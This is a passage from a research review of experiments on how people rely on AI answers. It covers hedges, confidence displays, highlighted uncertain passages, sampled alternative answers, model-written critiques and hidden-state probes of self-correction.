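The hedges in the second experiment did not depend on the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of hedges that did, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match: "I am not sure" with a low-confidence answer, "I am somewhat sure" with a medium-confidence one and "I am sure" with a high-confidence one. This selection closed more than half of the AUROC gap between readers and model for GPT-3.5 and about half for GPT-4o mini, but only about a third for PaLM 2.

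These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence to get good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.694 with the chosen boundaries but averaged 0.649 across all the boundaries they tried, still above the 0.589 for default explanations. Another experiment with 81 people and differently worded hedges gave similar results.

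Because the matching was simulated, no participant used a system whose hedges were reliable throughout. People who did might learn to rely on the hedges more, or might stop noticing them. The models are also old, and readers may find the errors that newer models still make harder or easier to spot.

Matching made the level of doubt in the explanations fit the model's confidence, but the reasons given for that doubt were not faithful to any doubt in the model. The prompt told the model to explain why it was unsure, however confident it was. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity, but its short "not sure" explanation ended by calling a different option correct.

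The better discrimination did not improve readers' own answers. Across the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time.

### When readers can look things up

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 participants eight yes/no medical questions and let them consult any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. In two of these groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

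| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |

First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on both, which could be due to chance. The group without AI did best, but the AI was wrong half the time by design, and participants in that group searched the web for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw the AI's answers without hedges.

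The study measured two kinds of trust. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, but hardly changed how competent and honest they thought it was (3.86, compared with 3.90 without hedges). A study with only one question about trust could have found either result.

Because the hedges were random, they could not indicate which answers were wrong. They helped by making people more careful, which also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Kim and colleagues estimated both effects in an exploratory analysis. When the AI was wrong, an impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy from 33% to 48%, and a first-person hedge raised it from 44% to 52%. When the AI was right, the impersonal hedge lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%, and the first-person hedge lowered it from 92% to 89%.

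From these figures one can work out how often a hedged answer has to be wrong for the hedge to pay off. If a share $p$ of hedged answers is wrong, an impersonal hedge gains 15.2 points on those and loses 11.7 points on the rest, so it helps only if

$$15.2\,p > 11.7\,(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must exceed 43%. For a first-person hedge, the threshold is 26%. In the earlier example based on the simulation by Yona and colleagues, about a third of the hedged answers were wrong, so a first-person hedge would help a little and an impersonal one would do slight harm. The thresholds are rough, since they come from eight questions and an analysis the researchers had not planned. They do show why a hedge can backfire on a model that is usually right.

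First-person hedges also seem to have made people wary of answers without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges had no such effect. Participants' own accounts fit this pattern, with about 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributing the doubt to limits of the AI itself, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. Even a short hedge can therefore suggest a reason for the doubt, though usually in less detail than an explanation of why the model is unsure.

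### Reliance on particular phrases

The effect of a hedge also depends on its exact words. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries. Participants saw only the first words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look up the capital later.

Readers relied on answers with emphatic phrases 89% of the time, and on answers with hedges 10% of the time. The rate was 96% for "I am certain", but 68% for "I'm fairly sure" and 52% for "I'm pretty sure". Readers relied on plain statements without any such phrase 86% of the time. A model that never hedges therefore comes across as confident, which supports the way the faithfulness score treats plain statements.

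The task probably exaggerates the effect of hedges. Participants had no other information, and choosing to look something up took no effort because they never had to do it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people saw a full answer with links, they agreed with hedged answers only 6 to 14 percentage points less often than with unhedged ones.

To find out why models rarely hedge, Zhou and colleagues also examined four datasets of texts that raters had preferred or rejected. The raters slightly disfavoured hedges, which appeared in 4.5% of the preferred texts and 5.0% of the rejected ones. They didn't favour emphatic phrases either, which appeared in 2.7% of the preferred texts and 3.0% of the rejected ones.

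A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger preference, which a chatbot trained with it would learn. On short answers about capitals, the reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

### Learning to correct a misleading signal

People who use the same assistant every day might learn how much to trust its expressions of confidence. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a game of 50 rounds. In each round, participants saw an AI's full answer, chose to rely on it or look the answer up, and then learned whether they had chosen correctly. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up left the score unchanged.

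When emphatic phrases always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. The signals were reliable in the remaining 30 rounds, but participants still chose correctly only 86% of the time. A third group saw five hedged right answers early on and recovered fully, to 98%. Each group had only 25 people. The researchers also removed the worst-performing fifth of participants to filter out careless ones, so ordinary users might learn less well.

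*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studied numbers instead of phrases. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched coloured dots move for a second. They then saw an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence as a percentage, and decided whether the AI was right. All colours had the same number of dots, so the percentage was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after every trial whether their decision was correct.

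| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence that was too high or too low about as well as they learned to use standard confidence. Reversed confidence, which was higher when the AI was wrong, was much harder to use. In that group, 44% of participants were at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

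To describe the learning, the researchers fitted a model in which a person converts the AI's stated confidence $c$ into a perceived chance $v$ that it is right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the gap between $v$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the group shown an overconfident AI, average trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. With these averages, a person would take a stated 60% to mean a 70% chance that the AI was right at the start and about a 32% chance at the end. When the AI's confidence was reversed, people who failed to learn barely updated $w$, which ended near zero, meaning that they had stopped using the percentage without learning to interpret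 it in reverse.

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether people recover from an overconfident AI because they tested different problems. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the AI was overconfident in the same way throughout, so participants only had to raise their cut-off from 50% to 75%. In the game, emphatic phrases came with both right and wrong answers in the early rounds, so no cut-off could separate the two. Readers can learn to correct a signal's poor calibration, much as an engineer can remap the numbers, but not its failure to discriminate between right and wrong answers.

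The dot experiment provides only limited evidence about chatbots. An ideal observer could have correctly judged whether the AI was right or wrong on 97% of its answers, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99, far above what language models usually reach on factual questions. Chatbot users also rarely find out straight away whether an answer was right, and they read explanations that may sway them.

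### What people take "confidence" to mean

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews, a survey and an experiment. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot. All participants lived in the United States and used AI tools regularly.

The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot that answered questions about a medicine and showed its confidence as a label, a percentage or a sentence. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between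 meanings during the interview.

Someone who reads "85%" as "checked" rather than as a 15% risk of error has no reason to check a drug dose. Interviewees wanted an explanation of where the number came from, and one suggested marking the doubtful parts of the answer. In related work, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares uncertainty shown for whole answers, steps and words.

A study of eight young people can reveal misunderstandings, but it is too small to show how common they are. The survey reached 1,000 adults but did not ask what they thought confidence meant. In it, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-play and entertainment. Only 39 respondents said they never checked a chatbot's answers. Those who did check most often looked for more information online or read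 the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods.

Surveys like this can show developers where people want a warning and what they say they do with one, but not how well people judge answers. About 95% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy, yet the readers tested by Steyvers and colleagues did little better than chance. People's reports of what they did can also be inaccurate. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had used the linked sources for 64–72% of answers but clicked on a link for only 31–35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source.

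### A label on a single screenshot

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The answer came with no indicator, with source icons alone, or with one of four displays of high or low confidence: a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence with source icons. Participants rated the answer, then learned whether it was right and rated the chatbot again.

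Across the four confidence displays, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked low confidence at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also received 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The researchers had assigned confidence regardless of correctness, so the displays could not help people find errors. The two effects did not depend on each other, and adding them suggests that if a display marked every right answer high and every wrong answer low, right answers would score only about 0.3 points above wrong ones.

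The type of indicator had a small effect on trust at first. Labels got the highest ratings and percentages the lowest, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator had no detectable effect, and correctness mattered far more. This is expected, because somebody who knows the answer doesn't need an indicator. The first ratings are closer to ordinary use, where nobody tells users whether the answer is right.

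Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues cite the larger drops after confident errors as a reason to prefer cautious displays. But high confidence had also raised people's first impressions, which left more room for a drop.

Participants had no decision to make, so the experiment measured trust and perceived accuracy but not agreement or decision accuracy. Each person judged only one screenshot and had no chance to learn whether the display was reliable. The estimated effect of 0.15 points therefore reflects first impressions. It could grow if people found the display predicted errors, or disappear if they found it did not.

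## Experiments with readers: marked passages and alternative answers

A hedge usually covers a whole answer, but a long answer can mix right and wrong claims. An interface can instead mark the doubtful passages, or show other answers the model gave to the same question.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, two of them wrong, and the reader has time to check three. A reader who picks at random finds 0.6 errors on average. If the software marks three claims and both errors are among them, the reader can find both. This works only if the marks fall on errors, the reader can recognise an error after looking into it, and the reader treats a mark as a reason to check rather than a sign that someone has already checked the claim.

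### Marks on answers, steps and words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared marks at three levels of detail. Its 192 participants, most of them with a university degree and none in a medical job, answered eight yes/no medical questions. For each question they saw an answer from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on four of the eight, and they could open its links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty. The other three saw one of these displays:

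- **Whole answer:** a red bar showing the percentage of uncertainty that the model stated.
- **Reasoning step:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage based on what the model stated.
- **Word:** red shading based on token probabilities, darker for less probable words.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
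|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

Word-level marks raised agreement from 67% to 73%. The increase was about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so readers accepted more answers but were no better at choosing which to accept. Most words in a fluent answer are fairly probable, and an answer with only a few dark patches may look safe. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others found it distracting.

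Step-level marks did not change agreement, but they reduced checking. Participants who saw the marks opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without marks, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The size of the drop in link use is uncertain, because a breakdown elsewhere in the paper gives the same group much lower rates, 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram instead of outside sources. One participant saw no need to check because the tool had summarised the key information.

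None of the displays improved accuracy. The questions were hard, and checking didn't always help. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. The researchers also did not try to calibrate the model's uncertainty, so the marks may not have pointed to the errors.

The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word marks came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used confidence the model stated. A single bar is also easier to take in than a diagram or a shaded page. The researchers kept the text of the answers the same and argue that each level needs its own method to be realistic, but the experiment still compares three complete designs. Isolating the effect of detail would require showing one signal at all three levels in a similar style.

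### Improbable code and code that people change

Programmers can check code by running it, which is easier than checking the answer to a medical question. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python tasks. Each task came with faulty code from OpenAI's Codex model, and participants had ten minutes to fix it.

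Every participant worked once without highlights and once with each of two kinds of highlights. One kind marked tokens to which Codex had given a probability below about 0.69. The other marked tokens that people were likely to edit. To find these, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the code in advance, six for each task, and highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. Both kinds covered about the same amount of text.

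| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no measurable benefit. Programmers were clearly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted, but only marginally faster than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. All of these results are harder to interpret because 44% of attempts with likely edits highlighted, and 70% in the other two conditions, reached the time limit.

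The two signals differ because a token can be improbable without being wrong. A variable can have many sensible names, so each has a low probability. In a task on writing numbers in base 7, the main mistake was an extra "0" at the end of every result. The likely-edit highlights marked only that "0", while the probability highlights marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return".

Programmers left 35% of the likely-edit tokens unchanged when these were highlighted, compared with 54% of the same tokens when they were not. For improbable tokens, the figures were 74% and 77%, so highlighting them hardly affected what people changed.

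The likely-edit highlights came from other people's corrections of the same code, so they do not measure Codex's internal uncertainty. They show that a mark can be useful without reflecting the model's uncertainty. The version in this experiment would not work on new code, but a company could train a predictor on its users' past edits.

Even well-placed highlights may lead programmers to stop looking for errors too early. Deleting the extra "0" made the base-7 code pass every test, but the code still failed on one case that the tests left out. Three of the nine people with likely-edit highlights submitted this version, about the same share as in the other conditions. They took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes without highlights and 9.1 minutes with improbable tokens highlighted. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that these highlights make programmers stop sooner.

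### Highlights and trust in AI search

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured how highlights affect trust. They had 4,927 participants in the United States rate answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Of the participants, 817 saw answers with highlighted statements and 814 saw the same answers without highlights.

Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on a 7-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.18 points. Some highlighted answers had green marks on well-supported statements and orange marks on doubtful ones, while others had only orange marks. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If people saw each version about half the time, these figures imply that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and that the mixture had almost no effect, although Li and Aral write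 that both versions lowered trust. No group saw only green marks, so the experiment does not show the effect of marking only well-supported statements.

The researchers, not the model, placed the highlights, using green for statements with valid references and orange for claims that conflicted with evidence online. They told participants that the colours showed whether Google Search had found similar or different content. The highlights therefore carried real information about the claims, but the experiment did not test whether people used it to tell true statements from false ones. A fall in trust could mean that readers had correctly become wary of the orange statements or had come to doubt the whole answer.

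People also spent less time on highlighted answers and clicked less. Neither version had source links, so fewer clicks cannot mean that people checked fewer sources.

### Claims linked to other answers

A highlight marks a possible problem without suggesting the right answer. An interface can suggest alternatives by showing how the model answered on other attempts. Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024) built such an interface, *RELIC*, after watching five people try to judge biographies with OpenAI's standard tool. Four looked at token probabilities but found that a low probability could simply reflect a choice of words. All five also regenerated the text to compare versions, up to five times per question, though one said that comparing more than three was too much.

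RELIC makes the comparison for them:

1. The software samples further responses to the same prompt and splits the main response into single claims.
2. It turns each claim into a question. "Rodrigo is Spanish" becomes "What is Rodrigo's nationality?"
3. It looks for an answer to that question in every other response and groups the answers by meaning.
4. A small bar above each key phrase shows how many responses support it (blue) or contradict it (orange). Empty space stands for responses that don't mention it.

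Readers can click a bar to see the alternatives and the sentences they come from. They can also select a phrase that the software missed, or edit the text and see how the support changes.

Ten people used RELIC to correct a biography of the designer Don Featherstone. They rated the tool easy to use (5.7 out of 7), and nine named the bars and the lists of alternatives among its most useful parts. None would have compared several responses in an ordinary chat window. However, the study had no comparison group, and its ratings measure what people thought of the tool rather than how accurate their corrected texts were.

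The participants' use of the alternatives is more informative. Some deleted any claim that most responses left out, while others kept such claims as long as nothing contradicted them. Several made claims vaguer. When the responses disagreed about the town where Featherstone was born but all the towns were in Massachusetts, two people kept only the state. Another changed "2007" to "2000s". This is sensible because it keeps what the answers agree on. It also shows how a reader can use the pattern of answers to choose a suitable level of detail, which models failed to do reliably when Yona, Aharoni and Geva asked them to.

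One participant accepted 1936 as Featherstone's birth year because more than half of the responses gave it. Another had seen models make errors confidently and wanted outside sources as well. Cheng and colleagues also warn that consistency does not guarantee truth. If a model repeated the same error across its responses, RELIC would show a solid blue bar, which could make a reader less likely to check the claim than plain text would.

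### Ten answers at once

A simpler design shows several full answers side by side. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability, and Anthropomorphization*, tried this with 19 people at a university, mostly graduate students. Each person considered one question and saw, in varying order, a single GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences in matching colours.

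The three displays did not differ significantly in the workload people reported, their trust in the model or how human it seemed. The study had only 19 people spread over four questions, so it could have missed all but large effects. The interviews are more useful because they show how people interpreted agreement and disagreement.

Some participants took agreement among the answers as proof that the model was right. After seeing the same main answer to a question about the density of Jupiter and Saturn ten times, one said they would not even check Google. Another inferred that the model must be drawing on a reliable source. Disagreement led some people to doubt the model, as intended, but one participant who saw differing answers about who invented the light bulb took them as a sign that the model knew a lot.

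Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if the wrong answer appeared more often than the right one, as it does in one of their own examples. In this logic puzzle, Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and both have brothers. The question is who has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten published responses begin by naming Keira. A reader who went with the majority would be wrong, though the two dissenting responses give a reason to work through the puzzle.

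Several of those responses also contradict themselves. One begins by saying that Keira has an elder brother and ends by concluding that Clarissa is the one who does. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that users take inconsistencies within an explanation as a sign of unreliability. These inconsistencies are in the text itself, so showing them requires no extra samples or special display.

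Readers who rely on this cue will miss many errors, though. When Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to exam problems, most of the wrong answers still followed from the reasoning given for them. Training models to write more coherent explanations could make the cue even rarer without making the answers more accurate.

Sources give readers something to check an explanation against. In the experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. The paper adds that broken or worthless links would presumably not help. Li and Aral found that such links can do harm, because reference links raised trust in AI search whether or not they were valid. An invalid link can therefore reassure readers who don't open it.

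### A list of passages to check

Readers given marked passages or alternative answers must still decide what to check first and how. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *U-Lens*, an interface that helps with these decisions. It is separate from Braun and colleagues' method of the same name, which maps doubt in hidden states.

The researchers first asked 12 people to read biographies and explanations written by the open model Qwen3-8B and highlight anything they doubted. Readers were suspicious of exact dates, names and numbers, and of vague wording and contradictions. Their doubts concerned single words, whole paragraphs and links between statements. They preferred to look up specific facts on the web and to ask the model about vague phrases. They ignored some doubts because the point was minor or would take too much effort to check. Most of all, they wanted to see which passages to check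 first.

U-Lens ranks passages by their estimated chance of being unsupported. A logistic model, the same kind of formula as a simple probe, calculates this chance from signals that Qwen3-8B produces as it writes. The researchers trained the logistic model on 7,059 passages from 150 generated texts, after another model with web search had labelled each passage as supported or unsupported. A separate step looks for tension between statements. When a reader selects a passage, a card describes what may be wrong with it and suggests an action, such as searching the web or asking the model to clarify.

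Eighteen people then tested U-Lens against a simpler interface that used the same logistic model to label each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants had to prepare a text for a teammate and could check only five points in it. Each person used both interfaces, with different texts.

| Measure | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on passages without an error (of five) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
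| Total time, in minutes | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Correct judgments about the checked points | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

People using U-Lens wasted almost none of their checks and finished sooner, but the difference in correct judgments could be due to chance. After finding the right passage, people still have to judge it correctly, and those using U-Lens misjudged more than a quarter of the points they checked.

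Because U-Lens combines finer marks, a ranking, explanations and advice, the comparison does not show which of these helped. The interviews suggest that the ranking mattered a lot, since 16 of the 18 readers used the list, scores or highlights to decide where to look first. Readers followed the main suggested action in only 43 of 90 checks. The researchers also left out texts with almost no errors, where more of the five checks would inevitably go to correct passages.

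The explanations made doubts more concrete. For instance, a card might suggest that the text had confused two locations, which gave the reader a specific point to look up. The experiment doesn't show that such a confusion caused the model's doubt, because a probability score contains no reasons. A plausible guess about the error can be enough for a reader who checks, but others might take it for a fact about the text.

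The list also affected how people read everything else. Thirteen participants said it drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, but six worried that it broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully, and another said they would never have checked a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. Mei and colleagues measured the checks people made, not the errors left in the final texts, so their results do not show how many mistakes people missed in the unmarked parts.

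## Critiques, counter-arguments and reasons for doubt

A critique, unlike a percentage or a coloured mark, tells readers what may be wrong with an answer, for example that a date may belong to a different treaty. A model can generate a critique of its own answer, called a *self-critique*, simply because somebody asked for objections, even if its internal uncertainty was low when it answered. A self-critique therefore doesn't always reflect uncertainty that was present during answering, though readers may assume it does.

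### Critiques as help for human reviewers

Two early OpenAI studies shaped this research, though their models are long out of date. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. Reviewers reported about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw up to eight of the model's critiques than when they worked without them. They edited only 15% of the critiques they used.

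Reviewers might have reported more flaws only because they believed false critiques. To check, the researchers had writers create misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the critiques valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't. The help therefore led reviewers to more real flaws without making their critiques noticeably less reliable, though the largest increase was in minor flaws.

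### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

The same models also gave each summary a score for how likely it was to contain a flaw. Saunders and colleagues compared this score with the written critiques by using each to choose between two summaries of the same text:

1. With the score, the software picks the summary that the model rates as less likely to be flawed.
2. With critiques, the model criticises both summaries, a person judges how serious each criticism is, and the software picks the summary with the milder one.

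The score picked better summaries than the critiques did, so the model has information about summary quality that its critiques leave out. This gap did not shrink in larger models, and it also appeared in a logic task. However, the critiques did better than the score in reading comprehension and addition, so the gap depends on the task.

The critiques had an advantage in this comparison because a person could dismiss the invalid ones, which makes the gap for summaries more striking. Still, the researchers suggest that the score might reflect the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor, rather than a specific flaw that the critiques left out. The doubt would then be informative even though there was no particular sentence to criticise, and an interface that shows only critiques would omit it.

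### Code critics and invented bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of code rather than summaries. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT. It caught far more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each task. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

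The critics also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. A long critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, the software generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is a predicted quality rating, $h$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a setting. A higher $\lambda$ gives longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs and invent more.

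Reviewers who started from the critic's draft could delete comments they thought were wrong. They found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist, though still more than reviewers who worked without the critic.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second rater did so in only 6% of cases. The comparison makes CriticGPT look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and the critique may have swayed the second rater.

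False alarms remain a problem in later work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of models that audit code, reports the false-alarm rate alongside the share of defects found. Critics can also miss clear errors. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI review systems did poorly at finding contradictions that a language model had inserted into research papers. Human raters checked 50 of these contradictions and found that 34% did not fit smoothly into the surrounding text, which should have made those easier to notice.

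### What hidden states reveal about self-correction

A written critique is hard to compare with a model's internal state, so Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used a simpler form of self-criticism in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct (yes or no), and had the model answer again. They kept the temperature at zero throughout, so random sampling could not produce a new answer.

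The model accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, about 755 would be right and 245 wrong, and the model would reject about 15 of the right ones and 78 of the wrong ones. About five in six rejections would therefore be justified, which makes a rejection a useful warning. Acceptance is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because about 18% of accepted answers were wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers.

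Earlier work by members of the same group found that a model stores an assessment of its answer at the line break just after the answer. The new study trained probes on the hidden state at that position to predict what the model would do next. The table compares the probes' AUROC with that of the best combination of other measures, such as token probabilities and stated confidence.

| Prediction | Other measures combined | Probe after the answer |
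|---|---|---|
| Whether the model rejects its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether it changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed answer is now right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The hidden state clearly contains more information than the stated confidence. But the first two rows are about predicting the model's verdict, not about predicting whether the answer is true. A probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would pass the same 68% of wrong answers that the model passes.

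The last row matters most for self-correction. When the model changed a wrong answer, its new answer was right only about a third of the time. Stated confidence barely predicted which new answers would be right (AUROC 0.524). The probe did better, but its AUROC of 0.614, based on 856 cases, is still weak. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.774. It reached 0.81 to 0.86 when Gemma corrected wrong answers that the researchers had supplied, possibly because Gemma rejected many more of those, which gave the probe more varied examples.

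Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, but most replacement answers were also wrong. A developer who lets a model correct itself should therefore keep the doubt in the text. "My first answer was probably wrong, and I'm not sure of this one either" would often be more accurate than a new answer stated without doubt.

The researchers also tested whether the stored assessment affects the verdict. When they erased the answer from the model's input by replacing the answer's token vectors with averages, the model could no longer tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring only the hidden state after the answer recovered about 74% of this ability. Removing that state from an otherwise normal run had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

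### When a critique is evidence of internal doubt

These results suggest that one test of a written critique is whether the model could have declined to criticise. If a prompt demands three flaws in every answer, the model will list three whether or not it is sure, so the list is no evidence of doubt. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) got better answers by asking a model to name three flaws than by regenerating answers until they resembled one another, but notes that the flaws may all be matters of style. Gemma's yes/no verdicts pass the test, because the model rejected wrong answers far more often than right ones.

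Selective criticism can still come from rereading the text, which another model could do just as well. *ACT as Human* (2025) used models' criticism of AI-generated image labels to decide which labels people should check. In a set of about 50,000 images, random checks included 4,866 labels that were in fact correct. GPT-4o's criticism of its own labels reduced this to 2,805, and criticism by the best other model reduced it to 2,692. Choosing the best of several other models favoured the outside critic, but the results still show no sign that GPT-4o's self-criticism drew on information an outside critic lacks. Barak and colleagues proposed a similar comparison for trained confessions.

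Interventions on hidden states provide stronger evidence, as they do for stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used them to link a one-word verdict to the model's internal state. A written critique also gives a reason for the doubt, and that reason needs its own test. For example, if a critique attributes the doubt to two conflicting dates, removing the conflict should make the model more certain.

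A critique that fails all of these tests can still be useful. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote code to restrict users to one folder, and CriticGPT's critique included a flaw in the check, which would also allow access to a folder with a similar name. A programmer can confirm this by running the code, whether or not ChatGPT was uncertain about it. But readers who cannot check a critique have to judge it by how convincing it sounds.

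### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* had high-school graduates judge DeepSeek R1's answers to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems, most of which they could not solve themselves. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different text alongside the answers.

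| Text shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

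The paper's figures do not support its conclusion that only the two-sided text helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers was as large with the full trace as with the two-sided text, and every kind of text gave a larger gap than the answer alone. The trace also raised acceptance only of right answers in this study, contrary to the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of correctness.

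The groups are also too small to rank the texts. With about 200 judgments per group, the difference in accuracy between two groups has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and more if judgments by the same person tend to be alike. The two-sided text's lead is 6.6 points over the answer alone and only 2.1 points over the one-sided text, so both leads could easily be chance.

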